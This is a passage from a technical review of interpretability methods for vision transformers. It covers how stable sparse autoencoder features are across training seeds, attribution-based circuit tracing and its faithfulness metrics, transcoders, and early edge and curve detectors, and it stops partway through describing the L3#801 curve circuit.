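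A stricter test checks whether a name predicts when the feature is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for language models by scoring each explanation on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it was not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar test on image patches would show how often a feature named "upper curve" is active when there is no such curve.

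*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* identifies L3#801 as a detector of upper curves. The feature's top examples support the claim that a strong activation indicates an upper curve, but they don't show that a weaker one does. This matters for circuits because one traced on a single photograph may include a feature that is only weakly active there.

### A second training run finds partly different features

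An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a feature belongs to the vision transformer, an autoencoder trained from another seed should find it again.

Paulo and Belrose tested this in language models. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner by both encoder and decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared between two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, and 30% between dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

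Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily reappear with another seed. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than older ones that penalise total activation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

The problem also affects vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 with ImageNet photographs and 50 passes through the data, a setup similar to that of the residual replacement study. Features paired across different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. In one comparison, the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" had no close counterpart in the other run.

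Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a second run and new ones replace the rest. The average similarity between runs isn't enough to establish this, because it would be the same if every concept had a moderately similar match. But Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of features in language models, one with close matches and one without, which makes the suggestion more plausible.

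Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy that builds every feature direction from averages of real activations, allowing small deviations. It raised the similarity between runs to 0.927. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the runs started from identical dictionaries, so their similarity was already perfect before training. With different random starts on Pythia 160M, dictionaries with this constraint converged about half as fast as ordinary TopK ones. The high similarity is therefore weak evidence that the features belong to the model. Brzozowski and Chung don't dispute that ordinary autoencoders are unstable.

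Some features in a dictionary are more stable across training runs than others. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable directions covered much the same region of activation space in each run, which suggests the autoencoders were dividing up real structure in different ways.

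Two features with matching directions may still affect a model's output differently. To test this, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from every token at one layer, separately removed the matching feature learned by a second autoencoder, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. After the sixth layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed. After the eleventh, 70% passed with a dictionary of 3,072 features and 41% with one twice as large. No pairs passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions, so these matches are very unlikely to be accidental.

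The 12% figure may be too pessimistic for the dictionaries used in the circuits. Li trained on only 4,000 photographs and penalised total activation instead of using TopK, which left an average of 552 features active per token in the sixth layer. Even so, 208 of that layer's 512 close matches failed the test, so similar directions are not enough to show that two features have the same effect.

### How many curve detectors are there?

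Curve detectors pose an extra difficulty because the angle of a curve varies continuously. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that covering the circle with more features, each active on a smaller part, could slightly reduce the loss. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found similar local, overlapping features for concepts such as years and days of the week, and concluded that only the whole group of features captures a concept's geometry. The number of curve detectors in a dictionary may therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's settings.

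Suppose a vision transformer stores a curve's angle as a point on a circle in activation space. One training run produces ten curve detectors at 0°, 36°, 72° and so on, while another produces ten at 18°, 54°, 90° and so on. The nearest detectors from the two runs have decoder directions 18° apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.95, well above the 0.7 threshold, even though they respond most to different curves.

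Li gives a formula for how much two features' contributions to a layer differ:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two detectors' directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the detectors are equally strong (r = 1), c is 0.95 and ρ is 0.8, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.48, nearly twice the limit of 0.25 that Li uses to predict whether a pair will pass.

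Both runs would support the claim that the model represents curves at every angle, but they would produce different sets of individual detectors. A detector for upper curves found in one run should therefore be attributed only to that run's dictionary until it appears in other runs too. To test whether L3#801 recurs across runs, researchers could train new autoencoders from different seeds, look for a feature that responds to the same angles, and check whether the same kinds of line detectors feed into it.

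## How features are linked into a circuit, and how well the links hold

No single weight connects two features in a vision transformer, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* estimates the links between features from how the network processes a particular image. The result is a graph for that image, with features as nodes.

Each node is either a feature from one layer's dictionary or that layer's error term. A layer's features and error term sum exactly to the original activation, so the full graph loses no information. Links join only adjacent layers, which is enough because the residual stream carries everything an earlier layer passes to a later one.

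### Scoring a link

The importance of the link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = ∇_d m × ∇_u d × (u − u′)

Here m is the output to be explained, such as the score for one class. The first factor is a gradient, the rate at which m rises when d rises slightly. The second is the rate at which d rises with u. The third is u's activation on this image minus u′, its median over the dataset. The product estimates how far m would fall if u were set to its median, counting only the effect that passes through d.

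Researchers call this technique attribution patching. They can instead measure the effect directly by resetting u and running the network again, but this takes a separate run for every feature tested. Gradients give estimates for many features at once, but these estimates rely on the effect being proportional to the size of the change in the feature.

For a class circuit, m is the class's logit (its raw score before the softmax) minus the average logit over all classes. A feature that raises every class's logit equally therefore gets no credit. The researchers can also set m to another feature's activation, so that the circuit shows what makes that feature respond. They obtained their curve and position circuits this way.

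Suppose m is the activation of a curve feature, and three features in the layer before it are active. The curve feature is itself the output, so the first factor is 1, and each score is the slope times the distance from the median. The numbers are invented:

| Earlier feature | Activation | Median | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising line | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| flat line | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
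| green | 4 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

The green feature is the most active of the three but ranks last, because it is almost as active in a typical image. With k = 2, the circuit would contain only the two line features.

The straight-line assumption can fail here. For example, the formula might predict that resetting the rising line will reduce the curve feature's activation from 3 to 1.5. But the autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring features at each token. If 1.5 is too low for the curve feature to be kept, its activation falls to 0, a drop of 3 instead of the predicted 1.5.

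### Working backwards from the output

To find a class circuit, the method starts at the last layer and selects the k features with the most influence on the class score. It then moves back one layer, scores every feature there by adding up its links to the features already selected, and again keeps the top k. It repeats this until it reaches the first layer.

Earlier work on language models ranked each feature by its total effect on the output through all later features. This can add features that have little to do with the rest of the circuit. For example, a texture feature might contribute 0.3 through a selected curve feature and 2 through a fur feature that isn't in the circuit. Its total of 2.3 would rank it above a line feature that contributes 1.5 through the curve feature. If only links to selected features count, the line feature ranks higher, with 1.5 against 0.3.

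The exact stopping rule matters little. The researchers also tried keeping a fixed percentage of each dictionary, and keeping features until their combined importance passed a threshold. Each changed average faithfulness (defined below) by less than one percentage point.

### One link for all the tokens

A line feature can be active at many patches, and from each one it can affect a curve feature at any patch. With 197 tokens, a pair of features has 197 × 197 = 38,809 possible token-to-token links. The researchers add these up, so each pair of features in adjacent layers has one link for the whole image.

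Adding across tokens also makes the calculation much faster. A backward pass starts from one number and computes its gradient with respect to everything that came before it. Scoring each token separately would take one backward pass for every later feature at every token. The researchers instead weight the later feature's activation at each token by its effect on m, add the results, and run one backward pass from the sum. This is about 200 times faster, because each image has roughly 200 tokens, and it takes a few seconds per image on one graphics card.

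Summing the links over positions removes information about where each feature is. In the toy curve detector from the InceptionV1 section, a rising line counted +1 on the left and −1 on the right. On an upper arc, the summed link from rising lines to the curve would be +1. This shows that rising lines helped, but not that they had to be on the left. In a picture with rising lines on both sides, the two effects would cancel and the summed link would be zero.

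The researchers justify the sum by arguing that neighbouring patches often contain similar features, so many token-to-token links are redundant. They accept that some of the lost interactions may matter, especially those between the class token and the patches. For a curve that crosses several patches, the sum loses the arrangement of the lines, which is most of what one would want to know.

### Correcting the gradient

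Gradients are known to be noisy in vision transformers. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace the problem to steps in which the network multiplies or divides two quantities that both depend on the input. They start from a property called FullGrad-completeness:

f(x) = J_x f · x + Σ J_b f · b

J_x f and J_b f are the gradients of the output f with respect to the input x and to the constants b that the network adds. If the equation holds, gradient times input and a similar term for the constants add up to the whole output. The equation holds for convolutional networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs.

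Multiplication can make gradient times input count the output twice. If f(x) = x × x and x is 3, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient times input is 18. Division can make it undercount. Layer normalisation divides a token by the spread of its own numbers, so doubling the token barely changes the result, and gradient times input adds up to almost zero.

The remedy is to treat one of the two quantities as a constant when computing gradients. In the example, the gradient becomes 3, and gradient times input gives the correct value of 9. LibraGrad does this to the divisor in layer normalisation and to the attention weights. It does the same in the MLP's activation function, which multiplies each number by a gate that depends on that number. The network's output doesn't change.

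Mehri and colleagues tested the correction by covering the patches that a method ranked as most important and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. On a ViT-B, the correction raised one gradient method's average score over four datasets from 48.1 to 62.8, compared with 26.9 for a random ranking. It raised the score of the simplest method, gradient times input, only from 37.0 to 38.1, and lowered that method's score on a set of medical X-rays.

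The residual replacement study extends the correction to its autoencoders, which divide each token by its standard deviation before encoding and multiply by it afterwards. The study treats the standard deviation as a constant too. It leaves the terms for the constants b out of its main analysis, although these terms partly reflect interactions between features.

Because the attention weights are held constant, a line feature gets credit for information that a head carries from the feature's patch to another, but not for influencing where the head attends. If a line makes the head attend to the patch where a curve continues, the line feature gets no credit for that effect.

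### Faithfulness, completeness and causality

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They used three measures, all of which depend on resetting features to their medians.

Faithfulness measures how much of the output survives when only the circuit's features keep their values:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

G is the full graph, C is the circuit and ∅ is an empty circuit. If the class score is 10 for the full model, 2 for the empty circuit and 9 for the circuit, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 7/8, or 87.5%.

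Completeness is measured with the same formula after removing the circuit from the model. If the score then falls to 2.4, the rest of the model retains 0.4/8, or 5%. The reported value is 1 minus this fraction, here 95%, so that higher is better.

To measure causality inside the network, the researchers reset the circuit's features in one layer, calculate the relative drop in its features in later layers, and average over all layers. If a curve feature falls from 3 to 1.2, the drop is 60%. They didn't compute causality for neuron circuits because neuron activations can be negative, which would make a relative drop hard to interpret.

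The table gives the results in percent, in the order supervised ViT / DINOv2 / CLIP. The "basic" circuits use uncorrected gradients and rank features by their total effect. The next two rows add one improvement at a time. The bottom row shows cross-layer attribution, which Rajaram and colleagues designed for convolutional networks and the researchers re-implemented from its published description.

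| Circuit | Faithfulness | Causality | 1 − completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, random | 24.9 / 24.7 / 25.0 | – | 81.0 / 82.6 / 87.7 |
| Neurons, basic | 23.0 / 25.8 / 29.2 | – | 95.2 / 94.9 / 97.1 |
| + selection by links | 26.3 / 26.7 / 30.2 | – | 92.4 / 93.7 / 97.1 |
| + corrected gradient | 61.4 / 42.8 / 32.4 | – | 94.2 / 94.4 / 95.4 |
| Features, random | 30.2 / 27.5 / 27.0 | 35.6 / 33.9 / 31.1 | 78.1 / 90.1 / 84.4 |
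| Features, basic | 64.9 / 58.9 / 50.7 | 46.9 / 42.2 / 40.3 | 94.2 / 99.0 / 99.3 |
| + selection by links | 74.2 / 64.1 / 52.2 | 48.6 / 43.4 / 43.0 | 93.4 / 98.8 / 99.2 |
| + corrected gradient | 94.1 / 85.1 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 54.8 / 53.8 | 99.6 / 99.8 / 99.7 |
| Cross-layer attribution | 56.3 / 41.3 / 36.7 | 57.2 / 54.8 / 55.1 | 92.5 / 93.8 / 93.5 |

The corrected gradient accounts for most of the gain in faithfulness, adding 20 percentage points for the supervised ViT, 21 for DINOv2 and 30 for CLIP. Selecting features by their links adds 9, 5 and 1.5 points respectively. With the full method, feature circuits are far more faithful than neuron circuits in all three models, which is good evidence that autoencoder features describe the computation better than neurons do.

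Cross-layer attribution matches or slightly beats the full method on causality but is much less faithful. It selects features that strongly affect the next layers, whether or not those effects reach the output. A circuit can therefore have real connections but explain little of the network's output.

### What the scores can support

Completeness is the weakest of the three measures. Random feature circuits score 78 to 90% on it, because resetting enough features of any kind disables the network. Even scores of 99.6% and above are weak evidence that a circuit is faithful, since the basic circuits for DINOv2 and CLIP, which use uncorrected gradients, reach 99% with much lower faithfulness.

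The causality scores have a similar problem. Resetting the circuit's features in one layer reduces its features in later layers by about 54%, but the same reset in a random circuit gives a reduction of 31 to 36%. Only the difference, about 20 percentage points, depends on choosing the right features. Some of that difference may come from features that the residual stream merely carries forward. In the one class circuit the researchers checked for this, the strongest link joined the features with the most similar directions in all but three pairs of adjacent layers.

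All the scores are also averages over circuits of very different sizes. The researchers measured each circuit at eleven sizes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the features in the largest dictionary) and reported the area under the resulting curve.

If the curve's size axis is linear, circuits with 50% to 100% of the features take up half the range over which the area is measured, and circuits with up to 1% take up only a hundredth. The results for random neuron circuits suggest that the researchers used a linear axis. These circuits have areas between 24.7 and 25.0%, and a circuit that explains nothing with half the neurons and everything with all of them would have an area of exactly 25%.

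This makes the comparison with random circuits more favourable to the method, since nearly all of the random score comes from circuits with more than half of the units. But it also makes the headline numbers almost no guide to how well small circuits work. A method whose circuits explained nothing with up to 2% of the features and everything from 5% upwards would score 96.5%, more than the 94.1% for the supervised ViT. In one of the ViT dictionaries, which has at least 3,064 features, 2% is about 61 features per layer, while the circuits drawn in the study's figures keep only the top three.

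So the 94.1% can't be quoted as the faithfulness of a curve circuit with three features per layer. The tests also used class scores as m, while a curve circuit explains one feature's activation. A curve circuit would need its own test, at the size shown in the figure.

Part of the advantage over random circuits may come from error terms, which nobody can interpret. Each error term counts as one node but contains everything the dictionary missed at that layer. A method that ranks nodes by importance can select error terms early, while a random choice among thousands of nodes rarely includes them. The published scores don't show how much of the advantage comes from error terms.

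### How the choice of test changes the score

Work on language models gives a reason to distrust faithfulness scores in general. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. The original study found that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's preference for the correct name.

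The score depended heavily on details that seem minor. Removing links instead of whole attention heads raised it substantially. Replacing activations with those from a different sentence, instead of with an average over many sentences, lowered it. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gave a higher score than taking a percentage of the averages. Some combinations of these choices produced scores above 100% or below 0%.

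Scores for individual sentences also varied widely around the average. The middle half could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The residual replacement study reports averages over its 1,500 images, which don't show whether a typical image scores close to 94% or whether many good circuits make up for some bad ones.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the way researchers remove the rest of the network partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly. One of its links carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The link seems unnecessary when its values are replaced with those from another input, because nothing changes, but replacing them with zeros breaks the model. A vision transformer's position embeddings are also the same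 for every image, so using the median as the neutral value may affect which position features seem to matter.

They also recommend testing a circuit's links by removing them. The three measures above all reset features, which changes everything that depends on those features. None blocks one feature's effect on another while leaving its other effects in place. The selected features have therefore passed a test as a group, but the only evidence for the individual links between them is the gradient estimate.

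The researchers capped every score at 100%, because a circuit can score higher than the full model if it leaves out features that lower the output. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one feature circuit scored 348%. The cap stops such cases from inflating the average, but a circuit that more than triples the output would still count as perfect.

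### What the links skip

The method doesn't model attention or the MLPs explicitly, but both affect the gradients, so a link from a line feature to a curve feature includes their effects between the two layers. Because the link is a single number, it doesn't show which head moved the information, from which patch to which, or whether the MLP combined two lines or passed one of them on.

This was deliberate, because a graph with separate nodes for each of 197 tokens would be too large for a person to read. Language model researchers usually trace circuits on sentences with only a handful of tokens. The researchers leave the missing modules for future work. Two studies from 2026 model parts of what the links skip, one by imitating the MLPs and the other by tracing connections between attention heads and MLPs.

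### Imitating the MLPs with transcoders

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a computation. It receives the input of an MLP and is trained to predict the MLP's output through a small number of active features. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a version in which features from earlier layers also contribute directly to later outputs:

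ŷ_j = Σ_{i ≤ j} z_i W_{i→j}

Here z_i is the list of feature activations at layer i, W_{i→j} is a learned matrix, and ŷ_j is the predicted output of the MLP at layer j. Each feature adds to this prediction a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so its contribution can be read from the matrix without a gradient. In this respect, a transcoder's links are more like InceptionV1's weights than the links above are.

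The researchers trained transcoders for two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. Each layer has 16 times as many features as there are numbers in a token's vector. In the TopK version, 128 features are active per token. On average across layers, the transcoders explained 85 to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, depending on the model, the images and the sparsity rule. In ViT-B/32, the first and last layers were the easiest to imitate, and layers 7 to 9 were the hardest.

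A harder test is to replace the MLPs with the transcoders, so that errors in one layer feed into the next. The table shows how this affects CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy on images from 100 ImageNet classes. The model classifies each image by comparing it with captions made from the class names. With its original MLPs, it classifies 80.42% of the images correctly.

| Layers with replaced MLPs | Replaced for the class token only | Replaced for all tokens |
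|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 80.72% | 80.58% |
| 7–11 | 80.72% | 80.44% |
| 3–11 | 80.78% | 75.36% |
| 0–11 | 80.86% | 68.90% |

The replacement works for the class token and for late layers. It fails when it includes the patch tokens in early layers, where line and curve detectors appear. ViT-B/16, the CLIP model size used in the residual replacement study, has smaller patches and is easier to imitate. Replacing every MLP with TopK transcoders for all tokens lowers its accuracy from 84.34% to 80.94%. Transcoders that instead learn a threshold for each feature lower it to 83.12%.

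Letting features skip layers didn't make the replacement more accurate. Ordinary transcoders, which use only the features of their own layer, reached 70.10% where the cross-layer version reached 68.90%. The advantage of the cross-layer version is that it divides each output among the layers that produced it. The share of layer i is

share(i → j) = (c_i · ŷ_j) / (ŷ_j · ŷ_j)

where c_i is its contribution. If two layers contribute (3, 0) and (1, 2), the output is (4, 2), and their shares are 12/20 and 8/20, or 60% and 40%.

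For patch tokens, most of each MLP's output came from features of the same layer. For the class token, it came from features of many earlier layers. To test whether these shares are meaningful, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the layer with the largest share from the final MLP's output in ViT-B/32. On the 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four layers gave 80.56%. On CIFAR-100, the two interventions lowered accuracy almost equally, from 61.31% to 59.68% with the layer removed and to 59.96% with only the top four kept. The shares therefore identify the important layers well on ImageNet but only slightly on CIFAR-100.

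These shares are for whole layers. The study doesn't trace a circuit from one named feature to another. Its transcoders imitate only the MLPs, and the researchers leave attention to future work.

### Tracing connections between heads and MLPs

Vi-CD, the method in *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), includes attention by using different nodes, namely attention heads and MLPs. A link is what one node adds to the input of another through the residual stream. The nodes have no names such as "curve" or "green", so a Vi-CD circuit shows the route information takes but not what the information is.

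Vi-CD runs the network on two versions of each picture, the original and a copy in which a program has cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. It then goes through the links one at a time, replacing what each link carries for the original picture with what it carries for the altered one. If the score of the correct class barely changes, Vi-CD removes the link and continues with the smaller network. The links that remain form the circuit.

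This method intervenes directly on each link, which the residual replacement study does not do. It is slow, so the researchers simplified the graph by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input. This reduces the number of links by roughly the number of heads, but the graph no longer shows which head receives the information. Because both pictures have the same background, links that carry only background information make no difference and are left out.

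Żukowska and colleagues measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy on its class, so their figures aren't comparable with the 94.1% above. In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the links kept almost all of the accuracy. The best gradient-based alternative, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many links for similar accuracy. Plain attribution patching of links, which uses one uncorrected gradient, did little better than removing links at random. Uncorrected gradients also did poorly in the residual replacement study. The comparison didn't include LibraGrad's correction, so it doesn't show how well corrected gradients would do on the same graph.

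The researchers also used their circuits to make a CLIP ViT-B/32 less vulnerable to attacks in which the name of another object, written on a photograph, can cause the model to misclassify it. They found the circuits that respond to such text and weakened the text's effect along the links in those circuits. With one large word on the picture, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. They had set the strength of the intervention to prevent about 90% of the attacks, so the small loss of accuracy is the more telling result. Intervening on the same number of random links suppressed the attacks much less, which is good evidence that the circuits contain the links that matter for these attacks.

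The method doesn't find the same circuit every time. The researchers extracted 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. Two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity (the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either) of 0.6 to 0.8. If each circuit has 100 links, they share about 75 to 89.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as redundancy in the network, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. But some of it must come from the procedure, because using more photographs made the circuits more similar, and an early choice about one link affects all later ones. Links that start at attention heads were the least stable in both models, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

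## Edge, line and curve detectors in three transformers

The first step in a vision transformer, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a token using only that patch's pixels. At this point the network can detect only what a weighted sum over one patch can, which includes some edges but not all.

### What a weighted sum can and cannot detect

In an invented example, a patch is four pixels wide and one pixel high, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark. A filter with the weights (+1, +1, −1, −1) compares the left half with the right half.

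| Patch | Pixels | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| bright on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| bright on the right | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −2 |
| uniform | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| edge one pixel further left | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| bright line in the middle | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

The filter detects an edge at one position, with a particular side bright. It misses the line, but a second filter with the weights (−1, +1, +1, −1) would detect it.

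No choice of weights gives an edge detector that ignores which side is bright. Let g be a plain grey patch, and let p be the pattern that turns it into an edge when added. Subtracting p gives the same edge with light and dark swapped. For any weighted sum s, with or without an added constant,

s(g + p) + s(g − p) = 2 s(g)

A filter's responses to an edge and to its reverse therefore average to its response to plain grey. A filter that responds equally to both edges responds just as strongly to a plain grey patch, so it isn't detecting edges.

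A nonlinear step solves the problem. If two units have opposite weights and each sets its negative values to zero, their sum is

max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

This value is 2 for both edges in the table and 0 for the uniform patch. InceptionV1 does the same in its second layer, which adds pairs of opposite Gabor filters. In a vision transformer, the first MLP is an obvious place for this computation, since the MLP applies a nonlinear function to 3,072 numbers per token.

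A sparse autoencoder also sets low scores to zero, but a single feature can respond to both directions of contrast only if the network's own nonlinearity makes this possible. Each feature's score is one weighted sum of the token's (normalised) numbers, so an autoencoder trained directly on patch embeddings could at best learn two features for a given pattern, one for each direction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* doesn't define layer 0, but it is presumably the output of the first attention and MLP steps. If so, the paper's layer-0 features could already ignore the direction of contrast, but names such as "line" don't show whether they do.

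### How quickly boundaries become readable

A linear probe, a single weighted sum trained to predict some property from a network's activations, shows how much the nonlinear layers add. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained such probes on a supervised ViT-B/16 to predict from one patch's token whether the patch overlapped a contour that most human annotators had marked. About a third of the patches overlapped such a contour.

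Sanghavi measured success by average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every boundary patch above every non-boundary patch. A random ranking scores about 0.34, the share of patches that are boundary patches.

| After | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| patch embedding | 0.456 | 0.392 |
| 3 layers | 0.817 | 0.597 |
| 5 layers | 0.833 | 0.601 |
| 12 layers | 0.617 | 0.593 |

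The probe does little better than guessing on the patch embedding. It finds 92% of the boundary patches, but only because it labels about 85% of all patches as boundaries. Most of the improvement happens within the next three layers.

Sanghavi attributes the poor start to missing context, because a patch embedding contains no information from neighbouring patches. A second reason, from the equation above, is that a linear probe on a linear embedding can't detect contrast in both directions. A nonlinear probe on the patch embedding would help separate the two explanations, since it could detect both directions but would still lack context.

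Sanghavi describes the untrained network's score as flat at about 0.60, but in the published table it rises from 0.392 to 0.597 in the first three layers, more than half of the trained network's gain over the same layers. Random attention and random MLPs already mix patches and apply nonlinear functions, and this alone makes boundaries easier to read. Training accounts for the 0.22 gap between the two networks after three layers.

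These results show that the tokens contain information about boundaries, but not that the network uses it or that any one feature represents it. The human-drawn contours also follow the outlines of objects, so a patch full of strong stripes may count as a non-boundary.

### Preferred angles

An edge detector should also respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists test this with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed gratings to several families of vision transformers, including supervised models (DeiT III), open reproductions of CLIP (OpenCLIP) and DINOv2. They used 720 images per model, combining 36 angles, five stripe widths and four phases (shifts of the stripes). They trained sparse autoencoders on natural images and recorded how each feature responded to the gratings.

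Their measure of how strongly a feature prefers one angle is

OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the response to stripes at angle θ, after subtracting the feature's lowest response. The measure is 1 for a feature that responds at a single angle and 0 for one that responds equally at all angles. The formula doubles the angle because stripes look the same after half a turn. A feature that responds equally to horizontal and vertical stripes also scores 0, because the doubled angles are opposite and cancel.

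All the model families contained features with a preferred angle, mostly in the early and middle layers. A typical feature's response fell to half its peak when the stripes turned by 15° to 40°, which is about as sharp as in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The study used different supervised and CLIP models from the residual replacement study, so this is independent evidence that transformers trained in these ways learn oriented detectors.

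It doesn't settle the question about contrast, however. Mohan and colleagues combine the four phases by taking the square root of the average squared response, and squaring removes the sign. Shifting the stripes by half a cycle swaps light and dark. A unit that responds +3 to one version and −3 to the other therefore gets the same score as a unit that responds +3 to both, although only the second ignores which stripes are bright. Mohan and colleagues also average each response over all the patches, which removes any preference for where the stripes fall within a patch.

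Gratings can't identify curve detectors either. An upper arc and a lower arc are both nearly flat in the middle, so their detectors could both respond most strongly to horizontal stripes. Telling them apart requires a stimulus that looks different when rotated by 180°.

### Early features in the published circuits

The residual replacement study includes circuits for photographs of ordinary objects, with captions that describe some of their early features. The captions mention edges and lines in all three models:

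| Model | Feature | What it responds to in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | L0#140 | letters on a street sign, as stripes |
| Supervised ViT | L1#42 | the same letters, as diagonal lines |
| Supervised ViT | L2#10 | the same letters, as curves |
| DINOv2 | L0#98, L1#69 | the gaps between typewriter keys, as lines |
| DINOv2 | L2#224 | edge regions of a goose |
| CLIP | L4#703 | the edges on both sides of a tennis ball |
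| CLIP | L4#1406 | the lower edge of the ball |

The street sign is the most useful example because stripes, lines and curves follow one another in successive layers. This order appears in a circuit that the researchers traced to explain a class score, not to find curves.

The labels depend partly on who writes them. In the DINOv2 circuit for the typewriter, the gaps between the keys are labeled as lines at layers 0 and 1 but as textures at layers 2 and 3. A row of parallel gaps fits both descriptions, and the examples that activate a feature most strongly may not show which one fits better.

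In the four CLIP circuits of this kind, the captions for layers 0 to 3 describe only backgrounds, colours and textures. This is only weak evidence that CLIP detects edges later than the other two models, because a class circuit keeps few features and can leave out an active line detector. The researchers did find line features in CLIP and traced a curve detector at layer 3.

### Tuning curves for transformer features

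To find out which curves the features prefer, the researchers adapted the tuning curves that the OpenAI team had made for InceptionV1. They drew synthetic images in which every patch contains a curve, and varied the angle and curvature from image to image. For each feature they then did the following:

1. They took its highest activation over all the patches of an image.
2. They took the highest of these values over all the images with the same angle.
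3. They plotted the result against the angle.

They applied this to the curve detectors they had found by hand in the second layer of the supervised ViT. Each detector consistently responds to a specific angle, and together they cover the full circle. The residual replacement study calls this a form of rotational equivariance, a property that InceptionV1's curve neurons have approximately.

This is good evidence that the supervised ViT has curve detectors at all angles, and much better evidence than a row of example patches. But taking the maximum twice hides how consistently a feature responds to curves at a given angle. If 50 images have the same angle, a feature that reaches an activation of 5 in all of them gets the same point on its tuning curve as a feature that reaches 5 in one and stays at 0 in the other 49. The second feature might respond only to one curvature, or only in one corner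 of the picture.

InceptionV1's curve neurons, and the features Gorton found in that model, passed a stricter version of this test, with separate results for each radius and responses measured in standard deviations. Without such a scale, a maximum activation shows where a detector's response peaks but not whether the peak is high.

Covering all angles is also a weaker property than equivariance, which requires every detector to respond in the same way to its own rotated version of the curve. A set of detectors could cover all angles even if one preferred tight curves, the next preferred flat ones and a third worked only near the edge of the image. Plotting the average response for each curvature alongside the maximum would reveal such differences.

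The test also doesn't isolate a single patch, because every patch in a synthetic image contains a curve. By the second layer, attention may have brought in information about the curves in neighbouring patches. An image with one curve in one patch and nothing elsewhere would show how well the detector works without those neighbouring curves.

### How much of a curve fits in a patch

The transformer's curves are also on a different scale from InceptionV1's. If an arc of radius r crosses a patch of width w, its middle departs from the straight line between its ends by

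h = r − √(r² − w²/4)

InceptionV1's curve neurons respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Across a 16-pixel patch, an arc of that radius departs from its chord by at most 60 − √3536 pixels, or about half a pixel. It turns by only 15° across the patch, so it is almost indistinguishable from a straight line. An arc with a radius of 10 pixels departs from its chord by up to 4 pixels and turns by 106°, which is easy to see.

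A detector that uses only one patch can therefore recognise small, tight curves, such as parts of letters, the rim of a button or an animal's eye. To recognise the rim of a large clock, the network must compare lines in several patches. The residual replacement study notes that early features in vision transformers tend to be more confined to patches than those in convolutional networks. If the study's curve detectors work within single patches, they are more like the tiny curve detectors in InceptionV1's third layer than the ten well-known neurons in mixed3b.

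### The circuit for L3#801

L3#801 is the supervised ViT's detector for the upper half of a curve. Starting from the picture, its circuit runs as follows.

Several features at layer 0 respond to colour contrasts, and they combine into L1#299, a line detector at layer 1. Corners and spots of colour also have contrast, so the line detector has to depend on several contrasts at once to detect contrast that continues in one direction.

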